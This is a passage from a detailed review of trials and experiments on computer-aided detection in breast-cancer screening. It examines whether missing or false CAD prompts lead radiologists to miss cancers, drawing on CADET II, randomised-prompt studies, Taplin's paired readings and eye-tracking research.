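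An earlier American study shows the same pattern. According to AuntMinnie's *Study finds that CAD improves mammography's sensitivity*, Freer and Ulissey read 12,860 screening examinations in a year and found almost 20% more cancers with CAD. According to the review *Modern Breast Cancer Detection*, the radiologists found 41 of the 49 cancers on their own, and CAD marked 40 and missed nine. If CAD marked all eight of the additional cancers, the radiologists had found all nine unmarked ones before looking at the printout. The recall rate rose from 6.5% to 7.7%.

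The gain was smaller in Britain. Khoo, Taylor and Given-Wilson (2005), in *Computer-aided Detection in the United Kingdom National Breast Screening Programme*, had two people read each woman's films independently and record a decision before and after seeing the prompts. CAD raised the sensitivity of a single reader by 1.3 percentage points, while adding a second reader raised it by 8.2. Because one reader could find an unprompted cancer that the other had missed, the study could count some of the misses that would have gone unrecorded at the Mayo Clinic. But both readers knew they would see prompts, and the study had no readings from people who weren't expecting them.

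This does not show that detection fell in the sequential studies. Their results are what would be expected if readers followed the label and missed no cancers because of the prompts, but readers who missed several that way could have produced the same results. Following every woman until her next screen would at least add the missed cancers to the count, but identifying which ones readers missed because of the software would require a comparison group read without CAD.

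### One reader with CAD against two readers

CADET II, the largest British trial of CAD, had a comparison group that read without prompts. It followed a study of old mammograms in which one reader with CAD had matched two readers. According to Cancer Research UK's *The CADET trial* (2008), the researchers worried that readers in that study would recall women too freely, "just in case", because they weren't under the pressure of real screening. They therefore ran CADET II on women attending routine screening in Nottingham, Manchester and Coventry.

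*Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* reports a trial that randomly assigned 31,057 women to double reading, single reading with CAD, or both, in the ratio 1:1:28. Nearly all the women therefore had their films read both ways, which let the researchers compare the two methods on the same cancers.

| CADET II, women read both ways | Two readers | One reader with CAD |
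|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected, out of 227 | 199 (87.7%) | 198 (87.2%) |
| Women recalled | 3.4% | 3.9% |
| Specificity | 97.4% | 96.9% |
| Recalled women who had cancer | 21.1% | 18.0% |

The single reader with CAD found one cancer fewer than the pair, and recalled about 15% more women. This is strong evidence for those who doubt that prompts do harm. Because it comes from real screening, where cancer is rare, it avoids the objection that readers behave differently when half the cases are cancers. The FDA estimates that double reading raises sensitivity by 5% to 15%. If that held in these three centres, CAD must have helped the single reader by about as much, even after subtracting any cancers the reader missed because CAD didn't mark them.

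However, the two procedures did not find all the same cancers. *Mammographic Features of Breast Cancers at Single Reading with Computer-aided Detection* (James, Gilbert and colleagues, 2010) reports that both procedures led to recall for 170 of the 227. By subtraction, the pair found 29 that the single reader with CAD missed, and the single reader found 28 that the pair missed. The 227 therefore exclude any cancer that all the readers missed, as at the Mayo Clinic, so the true sensitivity of both procedures was lower than 87%.

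Some of those 29 could be omission losses, but we cannot tell how many from the trial, because one procedure adds prompts and the other adds a second person. Imagine that a single reader without CAD would find 80% of the cancers, and that a second reader raises this to 88%. A single reader with CAD would also reach 88% if prompts added eight points and missing prompts caused no losses, or if prompts added twelve points and missing prompts took away four. To tell these apart, we would need to know what one reader finds without CAD, and the trial did not include that reading.

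A much larger American comparison has a similar problem. Gromet reviewed 231,221 screening mammograms from Charlotte Radiology, a North Carolina practice that read every mammogram twice until 2003 and then switched to one reader with CAD. AuntMinnie reports that sensitivity improved. Here too, the practice introduced CAD when it dropped the second reader, and the two periods also involved different women.

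### The unprompted cancers in CADET II

In a follow-up to CADET II, two experienced radiologists reviewed the mammograms and recorded whether a CAD prompt lay within each tumour. The radiology news site AuntMinnie reports that, of 201 cancers with known prompts, the single reader with CAD recalled 160 and dismissed 16 that CAD had marked correctly.

That leaves 25 cancers, and the report does not describe what happened to them. The reader can't have failed to recall all 25, because with the other 16 that would make 41 misses among the 201 cancers, and the whole trial recorded only 29 among 227. The figures make sense if the 160 are the correctly prompted cancers that the reader recalled. Adding the 16 that the reader dismissed would then give 176 prompted cancers, and the other 25 would be unprompted.

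Sixteen of the trial's 29 misses had a correct prompt, so at most 13 involved cancers the software failed to mark. Some of those 13 may be among the 26 cancers whose prompts were unknown.

| CADET II cancers with known prompts | Number | Recalled by the single reader with CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted | 176 | 160 (91%) |
| Unprompted | 25 | between 12 and 25 (48% to 100%) |

So 16 of the cancers that the single reader missed, more than half, had a correct prompt on them. The reader either failed to act on the mark or looked at the spot and judged it harmless. The second seems more likely for most of them, since 12 of the 16 were subtle. Readers missed 12 of the 31 subtle cancers that CAD had marked, but only four of the other 145.

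The type of cancer also affected how often readers dismissed correct prompts. They dismissed 5% of correctly marked masses and 10% of correctly marked calcifications, but four of the seven correctly marked distortions of the breast tissue. AuntMinnie's *Double readers top CAD in finding breast tissue deformities* reports that the pairs in the trial did better on distortions, which CAD is known to mark poorly. Missing prompts probably don't fully explain this result, because CAD had marked at least four of the distortions that the single reader passed over. The pairs probably also benefited from having a second opinion on what a faint distortion means.

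Even the worst case, in which readers missed 13 of the 25 unprompted cancers, would not establish a loss in detection. The software had failed to detect these cancers, and a single reader without CAD might have missed just as many. That reader might also have found all 25, which would make the omission loss 52 percentage points. To find out, the researchers would have needed another reading of those 25 mammograms by a single reader who had no prompts and expected none.

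## Whether the missing prompt or the harder cancer explains the loss

Both sides accept that readers using CAD recall a much smaller share of the cancers without a prompt than of those with one. Alberdi and colleagues attribute some of that gap to the missing prompts, while sceptics attribute it to the unprompted cancers being harder to detect.

The difficulty of the cancers explains part of the gap. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, researchers ran CAD on the earlier mammograms, originally read as negative, of 31 women who later had interval cancers. They classed 11 of the cancers as false negatives, meaning that the original reader should have caught them, and CAD marked ten of these. It marked five of the other 20, which had shown only minimal signs.

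Researchers have used two methods to separate the effect of the prompt from the difficulty of the cancer. One, which the British trial used, is to have the same readers interpret the same mammograms with and without CAD. The other is to place the prompts at random, so that a cancer goes without one only by chance.

### Prompts placed at random

In 2001, Zheng, Ganott and colleagues at the University of Pittsburgh published an experiment with random prompts. *Remote Patient Management in a Mammographic Screening Environment in Underserved Areas* (Gur, 2002) reprints their paper. Zheng's group had reason to expect harm, because Krupinski and colleagues had found that radiologists detected substantially fewer unprompted nodules on chest X-rays when the images had prompts elsewhere.

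Seven radiologists read 120 cases on a monitor. The cases contained 95 lesions, 57 masses and 38 clusters of calcifications, and the team had chosen lesions that were hard to see. Each radiologist read every case five times, once without prompts and once at each of four prompt settings. At two of the settings 85 of the 95 lesions had a prompt, and at the other two only 48 did. A computer randomly picked which lesions to prompt. The team also varied the number of false prompts, using 106 or 419 across the 209 images. The false prompts were real errors by the team's own CAD program, and the team selected them starting with those the program had scored as most suspicious.

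The radiologists performed better with 85 lesions prompted and few false prompts than with no prompts. Their performance got worse as the prompts became less accurate, and the team concluded that a poor CAD program could do significant harm. The averages for the unprompted lesions follow.

| Lesions prompted | False prompts | Unprompted lesions missed | Missed, but found by the same reader without prompts |
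|---|---|---|---|
| 85 of 95 | 106 | 5.7 of 10 (57%) | 0.4 |
| 85 of 95 | 419 | 5.7 of 10 (57%) | 0.4 |
| 48 of 95 | 106 | 14.4 of 47 (31%) | 3.0 |
| 48 of 95 | 419 | 18.0 of 47 (38%) | 5.7 |

Gur and his co-authors emphasise that radiologists missed significantly more unprompted lesions when fewer lesions had prompts. But with fewer prompts there were 47 unprompted lesions instead of ten, so the number missed would have risen even if the prompts had no effect. The share of unprompted lesions that radiologists missed fell from 57% to 31%.

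The ten lesions left unprompted at the higher settings seem to have been unusually hard to see, so that fall probably doesn't mean that sparser prompts made the radiologists more careful. At each of those settings, the seven radiologists together missed these lesions 40 times, and in 37 of those instances the same radiologist had also missed the lesion without prompts. Ten lesions were too few for random assignment to even out difficulty.

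The two settings with 48 prompted and 47 unprompted lesions allow a fairer comparison. A radiologist who reads a mammogram twice will sometimes miss a lesion that he or she found the first time. If missing prompts were to blame, these reversals should be more common among unprompted lesions than among prompted ones. With few false prompts, they were less common among unprompted lesions, at 3.0 of 47 (6%) compared with 4.6 of 48 (10%). With many false prompts, they were slightly more common, at 5.7 (12%) compared with 4.9 (10%). The counts also leave out lesions that a radiologist missed without prompts but found with them, which would offset some of the reversals. So ordinary inconsistency could explain most of the reversals, and this part of the experiment is weak evidence that a missing prompt does harm.

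The evidence about false prompts is stronger. At both of these settings, 47 lesions, apparently the same ones, had no prompt. When the number of false prompts rose from 106 to 419, the average number of these lesions that the radiologists missed rose from 14.4 to 18.0, or by about 8 percentage points. That increase was not statistically significant, but the increase in missed lesions that they had found without prompts was. All seven radiologists missed more unprompted lesions when there were more false prompts. If the extra prompts had made no difference, all seven radiologists' results would have changed in the same direction only about 1 time in 64. The lesions were no harder to see than before, so the most likely explanation is that the false prompts drew the radiologists' attention away from them.

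False prompts affected the detection of masses most, while the proportion of clusters with prompts mattered more for calcifications. Without prompts, the radiologists detected about 60% of the clusters. They detected about 75% when nine in ten clusters had a prompt, but only about 60% when half did. Either the prompts on that half didn't help, or they helped the radiologists find some clusters but led them to miss about as many unprompted ones. The prompts made no measurable difference to how well the radiologists judged whether the lesions they found were malignant.

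These results are hard to apply to clinics because each case appeared on the monitor with its prompts already in place, although the radiologist could then remove them. CAD labels require radiologists to reach a decision before seeing the prompts, so the experiment does not show whether deciding first protects readers from the prompts' effect.

The radiologists also had only one view of each breast and no earlier mammograms. Five of the seven were co-authors of the paper, so they may well have known what the experiment was meant to test, although none had helped choose the cases. Because the prompts were random, a fairly obvious lesion could go unprompted while a much fainter one was prompted, which seldom happens with real CAD.

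The benign lesions, 29 of the 95, matter less than they might seem to, because the differences between settings were similar for benign and malignant lesions. Memory is also an unlikely explanation for those differences, since the radiologists did no better on their fifth reading of a case than on their first. The quality of the prompts changed every 30 cases, so the radiologists had little chance to learn how far to trust them. The team thought this had probably made the effects smaller. But the prompts had little effect when the radiologists marked only lesions they were confident about, so a reader in ordinary screening who recalls few women might have a smaller loss in detection.

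### One reader who ignored the prompts

*Detecting abnormalities in noncued areas of digitized mammograms* (Poller, Zheng and colleagues, 2002) describes a related experiment with a single reader, the same numbers of mammograms, masses and clusters, and the same four settings. The reader looked for lesions only outside the prompted areas. Without prompts, the reader detected 76% of lesions. With prompts, the reader detected 43% to 60% of the lesions in unprompted areas, depending on the setting, a drop of 16 to 33 percentage points.

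That is a much bigger drop than the seven radiologists' results would suggest, and some of it may be because the unprompted cancers were harder to detect. The 76% presumably covers all 95 lesions, whereas the lower figures cover only those left unprompted at each setting. At two settings there would have been about ten of these, quite possibly the same ten that the seven radiologists found hard. If so, the single reader would have detected a smaller share of them than of all 95 even when reading without prompts.

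This problem does not affect the comparison between few and many false prompts. When Poller and colleagues raised false prompts from 0.5 to 2 per image, the reader detected significantly fewer of the unprompted lesions, which agrees with the results for the seven radiologists. It also suggests that omission loss may have causes other than trust in CAD, because this reader was searching where CAD had placed no prompts and so had no reason to take a missing prompt as reassurance. Prompts may interfere with the search. In one experiment in *When and why might a computer aided detection CAD system interfere*, untrained observers also missed more unmarked targets with CAD than equivalent targets without it.

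However, these results come from one reader and may reflect that person's habits. The task was also artificial, because no clinic asks a reader to skip the prompted areas. With four times as many false prompts, the reader had to exclude more of the image and track more boundaries, which may have made the search harder than it would be for someone free to look anywhere.

### The same readers with and without CAD

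Taplin, Rutter and Lehman (2006) used real prompts and had the same 19 community radiologists read a set of mammograms in two sessions six months apart, one with CAD and one without. Patient Care Online's *For Mammogram's Meaning, Radiologists Reign Over Computer* gives the main results. The researchers selected 341 mammograms from more than 56,000 American screening mammograms done from 1996 to 1998. In this set, 114 women remained free of cancer for two years, 114 had a cancer diagnosis within a year of the mammogram, and 113 had one between 13 months and two years after it.

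The readings without CAD came from people who were not expecting prompts, a comparison that both CADET II and the Mayo Clinic study lacked.

Overall, CAD made almost no difference to sensitivity. Of the women diagnosed with cancer within a year, the radiologists recalled 63.2% when reading without CAD and 62.0% when reading with it. But the results differed between masses that CAD prompted and masses that it did not.

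| Cancers diagnosed within a year | Sensitivity without CAD | Sensitivity with CAD | Change with CAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masses that CAD prompted | 82.7% | 83.1% | +0.4 points |
| Masses that CAD did not prompt | 37.4% | 30.1% | −7.3 points |
| Gap between the two | 45.3 points | 53.0 points | +7.7 points |

With CAD, the radiologists recalled 53 percentage points fewer of the unprompted masses than of the prompted ones. Without CAD, when they saw no prompts, the gap was 45.3 points. So about 85% of the gap comes from the unprompted masses being harder to see. CAD added the other 7.7 points, nearly all by lowering detection of the unprompted masses.

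Without CAD, the radiologists recalled only 37.4% of the unprompted masses, so the omission loss of 7.3 points amounts to about one in five of those they would otherwise have caught.

Patient Care Online describes the subgroup as masses visible on the mammogram, which would exclude tumours that no reader could have seen. These masses also appear to be only some of the cancers. If they were all of them, the overall sensitivity without CAD would imply that CAD had prompted 57% of the cancers, but the overall sensitivity with CAD would imply 60%. The drop in detection when CAD gave no prompt could be larger or smaller for calcifications and other signs.

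The researchers also found a statistically significant difference between CAD's effects on prompted and unprompted masses. Alberdi and colleagues did not report testing for this difference in their own data. Cancers diagnosed between 13 months and two years after the mammogram showed a similar pattern, which was also significant. These cancers were in different women, so a few odd mammograms in the first group are unlikely to explain the result, although the same 19 radiologists read both groups.

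Taplin thought the radiologists may have been deferring to CAD instead of trusting their own reading. That fits the figures, but the radiologists may also have become more reluctant to recall anyone. With CAD they correctly cleared slightly more of the women without cancer, as they would if they were more reluctant. The odds that they recalled an unprompted mass fell by 28%. The same fall in odds would have lowered the recall rate for prompted masses from 82.7% to about 77.5%, yet that rate held steady. Perhaps CAD made the radiologists more reluctant to recall in general, and prompts that fell on a cancer offset this. CAD would then still have reduced recalls of unprompted masses, even if no radiologist took a missing prompt as reassurance.

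The radiologists' performance could also have changed for some other reason in the six months between sessions. If most of them used CAD in the same session, that change would be mixed up with the effect of CAD. It would be odd, though, for such a change to lower detection of unprompted masses but not prompted ones, unless the prompts again offset the decline.

Two-thirds of the women in the set had cancer diagnosed within two years, so the exact size of the loss may differ in ordinary screening. But the loss of 7.3 points here is close to that in Alberdi and colleagues' experiments, where subtracting the general difference between the two groups of readers left an omission loss of about 9 points across all the unprompted cancers. The British trial doesn't contradict this result, because it could easily have missed a loss of this size.

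## Whether an unchanged average hid gains and losses

In Taplin, Rutter and Lehman's study, overall sensitivity barely changed with CAD, even though the share of masses readers recalled among those CAD did not mark was 7 percentage points lower. In their 2005 overview, Alberdi and colleagues argue that something similar happened in the British trial, where average sensitivity was also about the same with and without CAD. They think CAD improved some decisions and worsened others, and that these effects offset each other.

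The argument depends on simple arithmetic. If the gain is the rise in readers' sensitivity on prompted cancers when they use CAD, then:

change in sensitivity = (share of cancers prompted × gain) − (share unprompted × omission loss)

Suppose CAD marks 80% of cancers. If readers using it detect 2 more of every 100 marked cancers but miss 8 more of every 100 unmarked ones, their overall detection rate changes by 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 8 = 0 percentage points.

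The equation is true of any set of readings, so it can't show that CAD had an effect. Even if CAD did nothing, chance would usually produce a small rise in detection of one group of cancers or a small fall in detection of the other. The argument works only if the gain and the loss are too large to be due to chance.

### Recalls in the British trial

Alberdi and colleagues split the trial's recalls according to whether CAD had prompted the cancer.

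| Cancers in the British trial | Recalled without CAD | Recalled with CAD | Change (before rounding) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted (three-quarters of the total) | 86.0% | 87.6% | +1.6 points |
| Unprompted (one-quarter) | 42.9% | 40.6% | −2.3 points |
| All | 75.3% | 75.8% | +0.6 points |

The equation gives 0.75 × 1.6 − 0.25 × 2.3, or about 0.6 points, which matches the overall change.

The omission loss in the trial was therefore 2.3 points, or about one in 19 of the unprompted cancers that readers would have recalled without CAD. Neither this loss nor the gain on prompted cancers was statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval for the loss, calculated from the number of decisions that changed in each direction, is roughly −1 to 5.5 points. It should be wider, because all these decisions were about the same 15 or so cancers, so a loss of 7 points, as in Taplin's study, is barely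 possible.

There is some evidence that the prompts made a difference. Readers' decisions with and without CAD differed in 422 of 2,988 pairs of readings. For prompted cancers, 147 changes were for the better and 113 for the worse. For unprompted cancers, 73 were for the better and 89 for the worse. If every decision were independent, a contrast this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time (p = 0.027). Alberdi and colleagues also ran a test that compared whole cancers instead of single decisions, which was only just significant (p = 0.045). Both tests show that readers did relatively better with CAD on prompted cancers than on unprompted ones. The tests would give the same result if prompts helped and missing prompts did nothing, so on their own they are not evidence of a loss on unprompted cancers.

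The evidence for offsetting effects is much stronger among the women without cancer. When CAD did not mark a normal case, readers recalled 9.7% of the women when using CAD and 15.5% when reading without it, a significant drop of more than a third. When CAD did mark a normal case, readers recalled slightly more women when using it, 20.0% against 18.9%. CAD marked most normal cases, so the small increase almost cancelled out the larger drop, and the overall rate of false recalls was 18.2% with CAD and 18.3% without it.

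The same people read these cases with and without computer-aided detection, so they evidently treated a printout with no marks as a reason not to recall a woman. They presumably did the same when the woman had cancer, but the trial had too few unmarked cancers to measure the effect.

CAD also could have helped readers more than it did. Without it, readers made 314 errors on cancers that CAD had prompted. Sensitivity would have risen by 10.5 points if CAD had corrected all of these errors and caused no new ones. With CAD, readers still made 279, only 35 fewer. The average stayed flat mainly because readers acted on so few of the useful prompts. The loss on unprompted cancers offset only about half of the small gain on prompted ones.

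### Which features readers marked

To find out what led to the recalls, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2008), in *CAD in mammography*, examined the trial's paper forms, on which readers had drawn each suspicious area on a diagram and rated it from 1 to 5. They traced the marks onto transparent sheets to see whether each one matched the location of the cancer, a prompt, or neither.

The analysis excluded one of the 60 cancers because its paperwork was missing, and another 14 because every reader had recalled them both with and without CAD. In the remaining 45, an expert radiologist used the biopsy reports to identify 82 features that were signs of cancer. CAD had correctly prompted 48 of them. It gave no prompt for 33 of the other 34 and prompted the last one as the wrong type of lesion.

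| Change when readers used CAD | 48 correctly prompted features | Other 34 features | All 82 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a reader marked the feature | +1.6 points | −4.7 points | −1.0 point |
| Chance that a reader rated it 3 or higher (suspicious) | +2.0 points | −3.7 points | −0.4 points |

The same equation, applied to features instead of cancers, reproduces both averages:

marked: (48/82 × 1.63) − (34/82 × 4.70) = 0.95 − 1.95 = −1.0

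suspicious: (48/82 × 2.02) − (34/82 × 3.72) = 1.18 − 1.54 = −0.4

With 50 readers, this is about 40 extra marks on the prompted features and 80 fewer on the others. Alberdi and colleagues reported that neither average differed significantly from zero, but all four separate changes did.

The losses are better established than the gains. The team calculated one-sided 95% confidence bounds, which give the smallest plausible effect. For features without a correct prompt, the losses were at least 1.9 points in marking and 1.2 points in suspicion. For prompted features, the gain in marking was at least 0.7 points, but the bound for suspicion was only 0.01, so that gain would not be statistically significant in the more usual two-sided test. As with the recalls, many readers judged a small number of features, so a few unusual features could have had a large influence.

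CAD's output determined the groups in this analysis, so nobody could have chosen them to fit the readers' results. As in Taplin's study, though, the same pattern could have appeared if readers were more cautious in general and the prompts, where there were any, offset that caution.

The 3.7-point loss on features also doesn't measure the loss on cancers that CAD failed to mark, because a cancer can have several features and CAD may prompt only some of them. A reader who overlooks an unprompted feature may still recall the woman because of a prompted one. With CAD, readers noticed fewer of the unprompted features, but across these 45 cancers they made 1,254 recalls based on the cancer itself, compared with 1,242 without CAD.

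The readers seem to have used prompts to judge features as well as to find them. Their suspicion of prompted features rose slightly more than their marking did, which suggests that some readers became more suspicious of features they would have marked anyway. Alberdi called this an unintended effect when he presented the results at a conference in Barcelona. According to AuntMinnieEurope, a radiologist in the audience who regularly used CAD disagreed, saying, "That is exactly what CAD is for." If prompts can raise suspicion, a missing prompt could plausibly lower it, even for a reader who has already noticed the feature.

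False prompts had a larger effect than true ones. When readers could see a false prompt, they were 12.3 percentage points more likely to mark the harmless area under it and 4.9 points more likely to rate that area suspicious. Some of the extra marks may only show that the reader had checked the prompt, but the higher ratings are hard to explain that way. Readers therefore did not ignore the prompts, which would have been the simplest explanation for the trial's unchanged average.

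### Recalls for the wrong spot

Alberdi and colleagues call it a "false-target recall" when a reader recalls a woman with cancer because of the wrong spot. Their figure of 13.5% leaves out the 14 cancers that everyone recalled. If readers had identified all of those correctly, the share across the whole set would be about 9%.

Readers made 196 false-target recalls with CAD and 196 without it, but only 78 in each condition matched, meaning that the same reader recalled the same woman for the wrong reason both times. When a reader made a false-target recall in one condition, their reading of the same case in the other condition was a correct recall about 25% of the time, another false-target recall 40% of the time, and no recall 35% of the time. Readers were evidently quite inconsistent about the difficult films, with or without CAD.

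Since the totals are equal, false-target recalls can't explain why average sensitivity stayed flat, but they could still affect the split between prompted and unprompted cancers. False prompts might have added false-target recalls among the unprompted cancers, while true prompts turned other false-target recalls into correct ones. If both happened equally often, the total would stay at 196, and the 2.3-point omission loss would understate how many unprompted cancers readers failed to see. Alberdi and colleagues did not break the 196 down by prompt, so this is a guess. They also warn that other reasonable rules for deciding whether a reader has identified the cancer might give a higher or lower percentage.

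### Whether CAD hindered the best readers

The trial's average could also hide differences between readers. *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions* (Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues, 2013) reanalysed the trial by how hard each cancer was to detect and how good each reader was.

A cancer's difficulty was the share of readers who missed it without CAD. Eighteen of the 60 cancers had a difficulty of zero, and the average difficulty across all 60 was 0.24. A reader's ability was their sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, also measured without CAD. Someone who recalled women at random would score 0, and someone who made no mistakes would score 1. The 50 readers scored between 0.37 and 0.76.

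The team then fitted two logistic regressions, which estimate the probability of a yes-or-no outcome from other measurements. One estimated the chance that a reader of ability s would recall a cancer of difficulty d without CAD, and the other estimated the same chance with CAD. A stepwise procedure chose the terms in each equation, adding one only if it improved the fit enough to justify the extra complexity. The estimated effect of CAD is the difference between the two predictions:

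effect(d, s) = P(recall with CAD | d, s) − P(recall without CAD | d, s)

The estimated chance that a reader of ability 0.51 would recall a patient with a cancer of difficulty 0.28 rose from 66% to 75% with computer-aided detection. The estimated chance that the most able reader in the trial would recall a patient with a cancer of difficulty 0.50 fell from 74% to 51%.

Povyakalo and colleagues plotted these estimates and used the plot to divide the readers at an ability of 0.65 and the cancers at a difficulty of 0.5. They then examined the actual decisions in each group.

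| Readers and cancers | Decisions without CAD | Recalled without CAD | Change with CAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44 less able readers, 45 easier cancers | 1,977 | 90% | +1.6 points (95% interval 0.3 to 2.8) |
| 44 less able readers, 15 difficult cancers | 659 | 29% | not reported |
| 6 ablest readers, 45 easier cancers | 269 | 92% | not reported |
| 6 ablest readers, 15 difficult cancers | 89 | 40% | −14.5 points (95% interval −25.7 to −3.4) |

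The loss of 14.5 points is nine times as large as the gain, but it applies to only 3% of the decisions. With CAD, the 44 readers made about 32 more correct recalls of the easier cancers, and the six readers made about 13 fewer of the difficult ones. Readers made 17 more correct recalls across the whole trial, so the two combinations of reader group and cancer difficulty without reported changes must together have had about two fewer.

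In their handbook chapter, Alberdi and colleagues explain this pattern by arguing that less sensitive readers seldom recall the difficult cancers even without CAD, so they have little to lose from it, and any harm should fall on the readers who would have found those cancers. That is sensible, but the 44 less able readers recalled difficult cancers 193 times without CAD, compared with 36 times for the six most able, so they had many recalls to lose. The totals suggest they lost few.

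### How much the six readers can show

Povyakalo and colleagues, who describe their analysis as exploratory, chose the dividing lines after seeing where CAD seemed to help and harm. The gap between the groups therefore probably looks larger than it is, and they did not adjust the confidence intervals for this. The original trial had found no evidence that CAD affected able and less able readers differently. With six readers and 89 decisions, two or three people could account for most of the result.

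Regression to the mean is a bigger problem. People selected for an unusually good score tend to do worse the next time, because part of the good score was luck. The team chose the six readers by their performance without CAD, then used those same readings as the baseline for measuring CAD's effect. Their performance would probably have declined somewhat even if CAD had no effect.

The paper argues against a significant influence from regression to the mean because readers' ability was not significantly correlated with their sensitivity without CAD (p = 0.08). A p-value of 0.08 is weak evidence that there is no relationship, and even the direction is unclear because the paper gives a positive slope with a negative test statistic.

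The answer may even weaken their finding. Without CAD, the six readers recalled 40% of the difficult cancers and the other 44 recalled 29%. With CAD, the six recalled about 26%. If ability has little to do with sensitivity, as the authors suggest, much of the six readers' 11-point lead was probably luck, and they would likely have fallen back towards 29% on a second reading even without CAD. Regression to the mean would then explain about 11 of the 14.5 points they lost, leaving a difference of about three decisions. If the six really were better at finding difficult cancers, more of the loss is due to something else, possibly CAD.

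The team also fitted separate statistical models for decisions that CAD had improved and decisions that CAD had made worse, and found much the same pattern. This makes it less likely that the result depends on the choice of model. But all the models used the same readings, so any chance patterns in those readings could affect them all.

Alberdi and colleagues avoided most of this problem in their 2008 analysis of features by averaging ability and difficulty over the readings with and without CAD. They found a similar pattern for features that CAD had correctly prompted. Readers of below-average or middling ability, about two-thirds of the group, did better on moderately difficult features when they saw the prompt, while the most able 10% to 20% did significantly worse. This is better evidence that CAD hindered some good readers, although it comes from the same trial and again from only five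 to ten people.

Missing prompts can't explain a loss on features that CAD marked correctly. Alberdi and colleagues suggest that prompts may mainly distract skilled readers, or that these readers see so many false prompts that they learn to take a doubtful feature less seriously once CAD has marked it.

The 2013 results are no clearer about whether missing prompts made readers miss cancers. The six readers' losses on the 15 difficult cancers could be due to missing prompts, since CAD had correctly prompted only four of them by Povyakalo and colleagues' count. But when the team divided the cancers by whether CAD had prompted them correctly, it found no significant effect on these readers in either group. The small number of readers doesn't fully explain this, because six people reading 15 unprompted cancers make about 90 decisions, as many as produced the significant result for difficult cancers.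 The six did lose a significant 12 points on the 20 interval cancers, but CAD had prompted nine of those.

The regression's largest estimated loss was also on prompted cancers. For the best reader and a prompted cancer of difficulty 0.46, the estimated chance of recall fell from 71% to 28%. The largest estimated loss on unprompted cancers was smaller, from 47% to 31%. The estimate for prompted cancers may be badly wrong because it describes a single reader at the edge of the data, but it doesn't support the idea that missing prompts hindered the best readers.

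Later studies have mostly sorted readers by experience, which is only a rough guide to ability. *Who could benefit the most from using a computer-aided detection system* (2014) tested CAD on digital mammograms with seven breast radiologists and 13 residents. The residents' average sensitivity for masses rose from 63% to 68%, while the radiologists' fell from 74% to 73%. Among the radiologists, the three with at least ten years' experience improved from 69% to 76%, and the four with less experience fell from 78% to 72%. Because the less experienced radiologists started with higher sensitivity, these changes could be an effect of CAD on good readers or regression to the mean again.

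The same doubt applies to newer software. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer* (2025), a systematic review, found several studies in which less experienced readers benefited more, but many of its subgroups consisted of one reader. *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (2024) covered 140 radiologists reading chest X-rays. The effect of assistance varied considerably among them, but neither years of experience, specialist training nor familiarity with AI tools reliably predicted who would do better or worse with it.

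## Why readers pass over cancers without a prompt

Readers using CAD might miss an unprompted cancer because they look less carefully where there is no prompt and never notice it (reduced search). The other main possibility is that they notice the cancer, are unsure about it, and take the missing prompt as a sign that it is harmless (reinterpretation).

Alberdi and colleagues suspected that both happened in their experiments. They connected reduced search with earlier studies of simulated flight, in which students became less vigilant when an automated aid was also monitoring for problems. They thought reinterpretation would mainly affect ambiguous signs, and it would mean that CAD was influencing diagnosis as well as detection.

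### What each explanation predicts

If readers search less when they use CAD, their eyes should cover less of the mammogram and often never land on the cancers they miss. Even a fairly obvious cancer could go unseen. The remedy would be to help readers search the whole image, for example by hiding the prompts until they have done so, or by reducing false prompts that draw attention elsewhere.

If readers reinterpret what they see, they should look at the cancer, perhaps for some time, and the cancers they pass over should mostly be doubtful lesions. Delaying the prompts would then help only if readers kept to their original decision. It might work better to teach readers how often CAD misses a cancer, or to forbid them, as the device's label does, to withdraw a recall because a prompt is missing.

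It is hard to tell from recall counts whether readers using CAD search less or are reassured by a blank printout. In the British trial, readers using CAD recalled fewer healthy women whose printouts were blank, but either would have that effect. Readers who search less notice fewer harmless shadows, and readers reassured by a blank printout dismiss more of the shadows they notice.

Alberdi and colleagues also found in the trial that readers who had been unsure about a normal case without CAD tended to move towards "no recall" with it. This suggests that readers reinterpreted what they saw, since an unsure reader has usually noticed something. However, some doubtful decisions would change on any second reading.

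The marks that readers drew on the trial's forms fit reduced search better than reinterpretation. With CAD, readers marked fewer of the cancer features that had no correct prompt. If they had mostly noticed these features and downgraded them, they should have made more marks with low ratings, but the chance of such a mark fell by about one percentage point. Reinterpretation is still possible, because a reader who had dismissed a feature completely might not have marked it at all.

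### Where people look

Eye tracking is a more direct test. Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe (2012), in *When and why might a computer aided detection CAD system interfere*, tracked the eyes of 47 untrained observers in two experiments as they searched for a T among Ls on a noisy background. For some observers, a simulated CAD system marked 75% of the Ts and 10% of the Ls.

In one experiment, the marks mainly showed where the target might be. Observers with CAD detected targets better overall, but they missed unmarked targets more often than observers without CAD missed equivalent ones. In the other experiment, the marks mainly helped observers identify the target, and CAD did not significantly reduce detection of unmarked targets. In both experiments, observers with CAD looked at a smaller share of the display.

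Participants therefore searched less of the image with CAD in both experiments, but they clearly missed more unmarked targets in only one. Looking at less of the image probably matters most when the target is hard to notice, as many unprompted cancers are. Still, finding a T among Ls requires no medical judgement, and participants saw the marks from the start, whereas radiologists are supposed to search the mammogram before they see any marks.

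Searching the image before seeing CAD prompts may not solve the problem. Du-Crow, Astley and Hulleman (2019) proposed that people who know CAD will follow treat it as a safety net. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) reports that Du-Crow and colleagues' eye tracking showed people covered less of the image in the search before CAD than when there would be no CAD. Sequential studies such as the one at the Mayo Clinic could not have detected this effect.

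There is less evidence about what radiologists do. AuntMinnieEurope's *CTC CAD boosts readers' attention* (2015) describes an eye-tracking study of people reading CT scans of the bowel. With CAD, they looked at polyps sooner but spent longer on the scans, so CAD does not always cut a search short. *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, a paper on chest X-rays, notes that few studies have measured how CAD displays affect how radiologists search.

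### Rare cancers and untrained readers

Cancer is so rare in screening that a realistic experiment needs thousands of images, more than most radiologists have time to read. Melina Kunar, a psychologist at the University of Warwick, therefore trained members of the public, mostly students, instead. They looked for a few types of mass that her team had pasted onto real mammograms, which is a much simpler task than a radiologist's.

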